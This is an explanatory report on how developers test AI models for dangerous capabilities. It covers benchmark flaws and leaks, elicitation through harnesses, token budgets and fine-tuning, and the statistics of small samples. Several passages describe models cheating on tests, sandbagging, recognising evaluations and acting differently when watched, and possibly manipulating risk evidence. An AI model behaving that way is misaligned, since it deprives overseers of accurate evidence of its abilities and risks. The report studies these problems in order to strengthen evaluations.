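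The reassuring 1.4% depends on the assumptions. If half of all new models were dangerous, a model that passed the same test would have an 11% chance of being dangerous. If only one in ten were dangerous but poor elicitation cut recall to 50%, the chance would be 6.5%. Developers also can't look these rates up for their own tests. A medical researcher can try a new test on thousands of patients whose condition is already known, but nobody has a large collection of AI models known to be dangerous or safe. The arithmetic is useful for seeing whether a result makes danger more or less likely, but much less useful for estimating the probability that a real model is dangerous.

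### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. In a rule-out argument, evaluators conclude that a model can't do something dangerous because it can't do something easier. Once the benchmark is saturated, the model can do the easier task, so the argument no longer works, although nobody has shown that the model can do the dangerous one.

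The formula gives the same result. Suppose models have improved so much that the test flags 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, a flagged model has a 10.4% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 10% the developer would have assumed without testing.

A rule-out argument can fail quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal test results from "the past few days". OpenAI announced this the next day.

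A developer in this position can look for a harder proxy, run a threat simulation, or make a precautionary designation. A harder proxy may not stay hard for long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark meant to be more realistic than its predecessor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The developer should start building the next test while models still fail the current one.

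### Faulty tests

Mistakes in a test can produce both high and low scores. In the last year, audits of three well-known benchmarks found far more mistakes than most people who use the scores would have guessed.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts remove bad problems from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

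They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't. To pass one problem's tests, a fix had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The serious flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved everything else might still score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have reflected the limits of the test.

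The choice of problems affects what such an audit can find. Problems that a strong model often fails are a good place to look for tests that reject correct work, but tests that accept bad work are more likely to be found in problems that models pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and retracted the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of its 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This time the reviewers also found tests that an incomplete repair could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of its score must come from lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or answers it had already seen.

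Even mathematics tests can contain many errors, although a problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

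Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. If so, the errors had little effect on comparisons between models. They would have had a much larger effect on an indicative threshold, which is a fixed score. The faulty answer key could have kept a model's score below the threshold for months after the model should have passed it.

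None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can help with weapons. But all three contained mistakes even though specialists had checked them and thousands of people followed the scores, so there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in tests that only a few people can see. Developers' reports don't always include enough detail for outsiders to look for them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports had gaps, though each included useful details that the others lacked.

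### Leaked questions

A test also stops measuring a model's ability when the model has seen the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

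OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Leaks are especially misleading when a test is also faulty, because a model that has memorized the original repair can meet requirements that nobody could have worked out from the description.

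The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on data they haven't seen. According to Defense One (2026), it will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't yet help with the thresholds in preparedness frameworks.

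When test questions are secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and errors still got through expert vetting. Private questions may also not be private from everyone. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A good compromise is to keep the questions out of developers' training data but let independent specialists check them under a confidentiality agreement.

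### Missing human baselines

Suppose Heron answers 40% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly. That sounds low only because people are used to school exams. Its developer should be worried if practising virologists average 22%, but can probably relax if first-year students average 60%. Without a human score for comparison, the developer has no good way to choose an indicative threshold.

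The Frontier Model Forum treats expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on a key task, that task is probably still a bottleneck. As the Forum acknowledges, this assumes that help well below expert level isn't dangerous. That assumption seems reasonable when a single mistake ruins the work, but less so when the attacker can keep trying.

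A baseline can also be misleading. Experts who have ten minutes, no internet access and no reason to try hard will do worse than they would at work, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Testing the wrong experts has the same effect, and a small group adds sampling error. The developer should therefore report who took part and under what conditions.

### Vetting a test before relying on it

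The most detailed public guidance is recent. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* summarises the draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it and is meant for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. This guidance, the Forum's advice and the audits above together suggest the following procedure.

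1. Write down which ability the test should measure and where that ability comes into the threat model. Note what the test leaves out.
2. Go through a sample of the questions with a specialist who hasn't seen the answers. Include questions that strong models get right as well as ones they get wrong.
3. Try the test on existing models. If they already score near the top, it can't support a rule-out argument for a better model. If they all score near zero, it will give little warning of progress.
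4. Find out where the questions came from and who has had access to them. Ask the model to reproduce some from memory, and compare its score with its score on newly written questions.
5. Get a human baseline from people with the skills that the threat model describes, and from experts if the argument depends on expert performance.
6. Grade a sample of answers by hand and compare the results with the automatic grader's. This is essential when the grader is itself a language model.
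7. Do a small trial run and read the transcripts. Look for refusals and formatting errors among the failures, and for cheating among the successes, such as finding the answers online or disabling a check.
8. Set the indicative threshold, record the reason for choosing that number, and decide when to review it.

If no existing test is suitable, the developer has to build one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for doing so, which starts from what an organisation wants to find out. NIST's open research questions include how to make sure that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

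A flawed test may still provide good evidence if its flaws all push scores the same way. Leaked answers and lenient grading raise scores, so a low score is still a good sign that the model lacks the ability, as long as it was trying. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the test's only flaw is that it rejects some correct work. SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and overly strict grading, which made both its high and low scores hard to trust.

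## Getting a model to show its full ability

If Heron takes over the practice network without cheating, its testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and computing budget they gave it. A test score is therefore usually a lower bound on ability. OpenAI's framework adopts this principle, partly because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. But leaked answers, lucky guesses and cheating (which some models have done in METR's time-horizon tests) can push a score above the model's real ability.

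Lower bounds are awkward for a rule-out argument because, as AI Lab Watch objects, these tests are meant to find an upper bound. A developer can get an upper bound from a lower one only by adding a margin for how much further an attacker could raise the score. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team argued this way in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about the early tests that had lacked basic techniques. The commenter wrote that elicitation had fallen well short, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. That argument is reasonable for a model that fails nearly everything, but it would be a poor one for Heron, which needs only one more success in ten to reach its indicative threshold.

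### Removing refusals

OpenAI tries to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. That version may have to be a separate variant.

A refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. Suppose Heron refuses in six of its ten runs, tries in the other four and succeeds in two of those. Its success rate is 20% overall, but 50% when it tries. A developer that tests only the refusing version can't tell whether a low score comes from low ability or good safeguards, and its rule-out argument fails as soon as someone finds a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round the refusals.

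Training the variant takes staff time and computing power, and keeping it is dangerous because it will help anyone who gets hold of it. The extra training may also change its abilities slightly, so testers should compare it with the release version on harmless tasks.

### Tools and scaffolding

A language model on its own only produces text. *Scaffolding* is the software that lets it run commands, shows it the results and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. Software that also presents a test to the model is often called a *harness*.

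In the simplest common scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Engineers can spend weeks building a more elaborate one without gaining much. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither product appeared to give a longer time horizon. The comparison covered only two models, so it is mainly evidence that METR's defaults were good enough for those two.

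A bad default setting can lower a model's score far more. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

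OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes older material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Scores depend on how few actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but the organisation that runs the benchmark soon found a similar effect.

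### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's results on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

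| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, running in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so ARC Prize would not have saved money by using only the weaker harness.

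The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, and so credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. The adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

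The adapter score is the relevant one for a threat model about misuse, because an attacker has no reason to use a worse harness to keep a comparison fair. If these games measured a dangerous ability and the indicative threshold were 80%, a developer using only the Standard harness would have cleared a model that can score almost 100%.

Some threat models require testing with even more tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so they are unsuitable for comparison with the results of people who had no such tools. An attacker would have such tools, so a developer should include them in its tests.

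### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, Heron's 20% chance of success on one attempt would give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and a 1% chance would become 63% over a hundred. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same place, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, a rule-out argument based on single attempts applies only to attackers who get one try.

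In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much extra attempts and larger compute budgets improve models' scores. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted each task in ten runs, and in five of those runs the researchers told it whether its answers were right.

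| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated answers within a run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1M to 10M) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5M) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
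| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10M) | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The figures are average gains in points, and they can't be added together because they overlap. The first column starts from the budget that published tests typically use, or from the top of the range where budgets vary. The last column keeps the total number of tokens the same. The FrontierMath results come from only twelve problems.

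On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points if it was told whether it was right and 9.3 if it wasn't. The threat model determines which figure is relevant. A hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not be able to tell which of ten suggestions is correct, and may lose weeks on each wrong one. Even 9.3 points may be too high for the novice, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rates on most of the benchmarks.

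### Computing budget

Most tests cap the number of tokens a model can use, and a model that reaches the cap fails the task. The cap used to matter less because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from March 2026 in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

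Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, a budget of 200 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 41%.

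Token budgets affect time horizons even more visibly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon at 80% success on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI has said that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation. The larger budget also makes the past year's progress look about 60% faster, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

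A token cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI roughly estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. The attack in Heron's threat model would take a skilled team several weeks, so a test with a few million tokens can't show whether Heron could complete it.

Large token budgets are often affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 tasks (the number of short cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data) would cost about $3,550. A developer that spends far more than this on training can hardly cite cost as a reason for a low token limit, though tests of week-long attacks would cost much more.

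Extra spending doesn't help everywhere. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that it raised scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Testers can check whether their own budget was large enough by looking at how steeply the score was still rising at the cap. For a cap of *B* tokens and a score *y*, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

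$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

The measure *g* is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 42% with 50 million has a *g* of 6.6, so it is still improving. All ten models with data on the short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A developer can't treat a score that is still rising as the upper limit of a model's ability. A plateau is better evidence of that limit, but only for the scaffold that the testers used.

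How far to raise the budget depends on the attacker. Irregular suggests calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. An attack that costs $200,000 per success might be too expensive for Heron's extortionists but not for a government. The developer would have to repeat the calculation as prices fell.

### Fine-tuning and stolen weights

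*Fine-tuning* is further training on chosen examples. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove refusals and teach it missing skills, and the developer cannot stop them. OpenAI's framework therefore gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release the weights.

Thieves can also fine-tune weights that the developer meant to keep private. Anthropic says that at its higher thresholds a developer should argue that attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights. A developer that tests a model without fine-tuning it can rule out danger only from people who use the model through the developer's own service. To address danger from anyone else, it needs a separate argument that its security would keep out the thieves in its threat model.

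Fine-tuning is probably the most demanding of these methods. Specialists have to write good examples of a dangerous task, the examples themselves are hazardous, and the resulting model may be more dangerous than the one the company wants to sell. One attempt also can't establish the most the model can do, since someone who stole it and had better examples might draw out more ability.

### Models that underperform on purpose

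All these methods work best if the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Larger budgets and repeated attempts may not expose sandbagging, because the model's score could stay flat however many tokens it had, as if it had reached a real limit. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompt them to, but this doesn't establish how often they would do so unprompted.

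Fine-tuning helps here too, because if a little training on correct answers produces a large jump in the score, the model probably had the ability already. The method requires answers that somebody can check, so it is less useful for open-ended research. Testers can also compare results across related tasks. If Heron can write complicated network software but fails simple exercises that use the same skills, the testers should find out why before accepting the low score.

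Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on such reasoning and partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's training, expected abilities and elicitation. This is better than relying on scores alone, but part of the conclusion then depends on whether the developer's statements are accurate. Outside testers also can't always see the reasoning, as when ARC Prize couldn't read what its adapter preserved for Astra.

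If none of this settles the question, testers can use OpenAI's conservative upper bound. Suppose models similar to Heron succeed five times in ten. Heron's developer would assume that Heron can do at least as well, which puts it over the indicative threshold even though testers recorded only two successes.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Testers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

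A model that recognises it is being tested can still show its full ability, just as a student can do her best in an exam she knows she is sitting. Recognition makes an ability score misleading only if the model responds by holding back, and the methods for detecting sandbagging then apply. In a test of behaviour, however, recognition can make even a perfect result unreliable.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of all test runs, but never in the share *a* where it recognises the test. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs is

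$$\frac{q}{1-a}$$

If *q* is 1% and the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, it misbehaves in about 1.3% of the rest. If it recognises 90%, that rate is 10%. If it recognises all of them, it never misbehaves in testing, and the results don't show what it would do elsewhere. Recognising 20.6% of the tests would therefore change the estimate only slightly if testers had caught every case, but the larger worry is how many cases they missed.

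Testers can report results separately for runs in which the model appears to recognise the test, and they can base tests on real work so that fewer details reveal them as tests. They can also run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the model behaves much better with the sign, its good results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. Similar behaviour in both versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Monitoring real use is a further check, but it may find a problem only after some harm has happened.

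Anthropic's policy says the company can't guarantee that it will always have a strong argument against sabotage, partly because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic plans to supplement tests of behaviour with interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and to have red teams try to defeat its auditing methods. The policy also recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research on which risk assessments depend, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the main evidence. To follow this advice, a developer would need at least some tests that AI systems had no part in designing, running or grading.

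## How much a set of results can prove

Even when testers have chosen a good test and drawn out a model's full ability, the score depends partly on luck. Heron succeeded in two of its ten runs, but another ten might have produced no successes, or four. The testers want to know Heron's *true rate*, the share of successes it would have over an unlimited number of runs under the same conditions. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that rate.

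### Intervals for a success rate

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent runs, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Heron's standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 12.6 percentage points. Because the number of runs is under the square root, testers need four times as many to halve the standard error. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

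This gives Heron an interval from −5% to 45%, although a success rate can't be negative. A model that fails every run gets a standard error of zero, as if its testers were certain that it could never succeed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for language-model tests, and it works well with thousands of questions. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the usual intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

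They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, which includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the score:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Heron's Wilson interval is 6% to 51%. Its true rate could therefore be far below the indicative threshold of 30% or well above it.

### Three in ten against six in ten

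Real results can be just as uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the model had become twice as good.

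Wilson's formula gives intervals of about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the newer one. Intervals can overlap even when two rates clearly differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if both versions had the same true rate. A 95% interval for the difference runs from the newer version being 12 percentage points worse to it being 60 points better.

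These twenty runs therefore don't clearly show a difference between the two versions, but they don't show that the versions are equal either. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which suggests that it is better. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which uses more of the information in each run than a pass or fail does. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time.

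The shaded bands on AISI's chart of these steps show the range from the worst run to the best. A reader could easily mistake them for confidence intervals, but more runs usually narrow a confidence interval and can only widen these bands.

### When a model never succeeds

Rule-out arguments often depend on a score of zero. If a model's true rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest true rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

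$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the *rule of three*. After 100 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. The rule is rough for very small samples. After ten failures, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. Either figure is high enough that Heron's first score of zero out of ten would have proved little, even with good elicitation.

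Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people will try. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance that any attacker succeeds in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt can be at most about 5% divided by the number of attempts. The rule of three then gives the number of test runs needed to show that the model is below that rate.

| Attempts a year | Highest tolerable success rate | Runs needed, all failures |
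|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

A large developer could afford 60,000 automated runs, which would cost $600,000 at $10 a run, but it could not recruit 60,000 volunteers for a laboratory study.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter blocks all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be 1%. Real attackers may get through more often, because they look for the kinds of request the filter misses.

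Developers therefore can't usually prove that a risk is very low by testing a model on the whole attack and counting its failures, which is one reason arguments for ruling out a risk rely on easier tasks. If an attack has four independent steps and a model succeeds at each at most 3% of the time, it would complete all four less than once in a million attempts. But an attacker who can tell when a step has worked can keep retrying it before moving on, which makes success far more likely than this calculation implies.

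### How many runs are enough

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Heron's developer chose three successes in ten runs as its indicative threshold. The next table shows how often models with different true success rates would reach that threshold, and how often they would reach a threshold of ten successes in fifty runs.

| True success rate | Reaches 3 of 10 | Reaches 10 of 50 |
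|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 20% | 32% | 56% |
| 30% | 62% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | Over 99% |

If a true rate of 30% is dangerous, the ten-run test misses a model at that rate 38% of the time. The fifty-run test misses it only 4% of the time and also raises fewer false alarms about models at 10%. It does better partly because it has more runs and partly because its threshold is 20%, below the dangerous rate. A test with its threshold set exactly at the dangerous rate would miss a model at that rate nearly half the time, however many runs it used.

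Comparisons between groups of people need larger samples still. In Heron's uplift trial, eight of twenty programmers got into the practice network with the model and three of twenty without it. A gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time even if Heron made no difference. The 95% interval for the uplift runs from −3 to +48 percentage points, so it would be wrong to treat "no significant uplift" as reassuring. The developer would need about 47 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 15% to 40%.

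When success is rare, a trial needs too many participants to be practical. In the earlier example of novice attackers, the model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. A trial would need about 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Miller calculates that a test comparing two models on the same questions needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Under Miller's assumptions, a set that size could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

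Miller's example uses the usual scientific error rates, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. Those rates suit fields where a false alarm is the worse mistake. When a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, missing that ability is worse, so the developer should accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of a miss.

### Comparing models on the same questions

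If both models in a relative capability assessment answer the same questions, testers should compare them question by question, because some questions are hard for both and only add noise to the comparison.

Suppose Heron answers 128 of 200 questions correctly and its predecessor answers 116, a difference of six points. If the testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the interval for the difference is about −4 to +16 points, which includes zero. Now suppose they compare the existing results question by question and find that Heron alone solved 20, the predecessor alone solved 8, and the models had the same result on the rest. The standard error falls from 4.9 points to 2.6 and the interval becomes +1 to +11, so Heron is probably better.

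The comparison supports the developer's claim that Heron is no more dangerous than its predecessor only if a gain of 11 points, the upper end of this interval, would be too small to matter.

### Questions that come in clusters

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. But many tests include several questions about one passage, or repeat the same problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten such questions can provide little more evidence than one.

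Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. For clusters of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *ρ* measures how similar results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from shared templates. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, scores typically varied by 9.2 points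 if the problems came from 10 templates and by 2.7 points if they came from 100.

The loss is sometimes much smaller. In SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project are less alike, and Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Statistical corrections work badly when there are very few clusters, because it is hard to tell from so few how much clusters differ. Qiu suggests estimating that variation from earlier models' results.

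Heron's ten runs on one practice network are a single cluster. They can show how often Heron takes over that network, but they provide almost no evidence about how much its success rate varies between networks. The intervals for Mythos Preview have the same limitation. The version that completed AISI's company-network simulation in three of ten attempts never completed the second simulation.

Repeating each question has a similar limit, because it averages out the model's inconsistency but not the effect of which questions were chosen. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the budget allows either, adding new questions usually helps more than repeating old ones.

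### Combining weak tests

A developer rarely has one test good enough to establish a model's risk level, so it combines several. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. These include beating the human expert average on two benchmarks, raising novices' success by 30 points, and having most of an expert panel judge that it needs stronger safeguards.

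The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose each of five tests catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The first and last columns below assume the tests' errors are independent. The middle column adds a 10% chance of a shared flaw that hides the ability from all five.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Caught, with a possible shared flaw | Safe models flagged |
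|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 70% | 63% | 20% |
| Any of five | 99.8% | 90% | 67% |
| At least three of five | 84% | 75% | 6% |

If the tests make mistakes independently, flagging a model when it fails at least three of five tests misses fewer dangerous models and flags fewer safe ones than relying on a single test. Flagging a model after any one failure misses almost no dangerous models, but it also flags two-thirds of safe ones, so it makes sense only if a flag leads to further testing.

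The middle column is more realistic. As long as the flaw affects every test, the developer can't catch more than 90% of dangerous models, however many tests it adds. Five biology tests might all use a model that refuses some questions, the same harness that drops the model's notes, or the same automated grader. A model that deliberately underperforms could also score low on all five. Five low scores would then look like strong agreement but provide little more evidence than one.

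Before combining results, testers should list what could make each test wrong and look for causes that tests have in common. Replacing one of five similar benchmarks with a trial with human participants, or with a test that an outside team runs using its own software, often strengthens the evidence more than adding a sixth. Even these different tests may share a flaw, for example if they all use a version of the model that is weaker than the one the company releases.

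### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

A result depends on many choices testers make, such as how many runs to do, which failures to blame on broken software, how to score partial success and which comparison to report. If they try ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't real, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Analyses of the same data are usually related, which lowers the figure, but a team that hopes for a reassuring answer still has several chances to find one.

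Results also depend on which version of a test is used. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later used a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after OpenAI's report, so this was not an attempt to hide progress. But a developer that had both sets of results could choose which to report, and so whether to show any progress.

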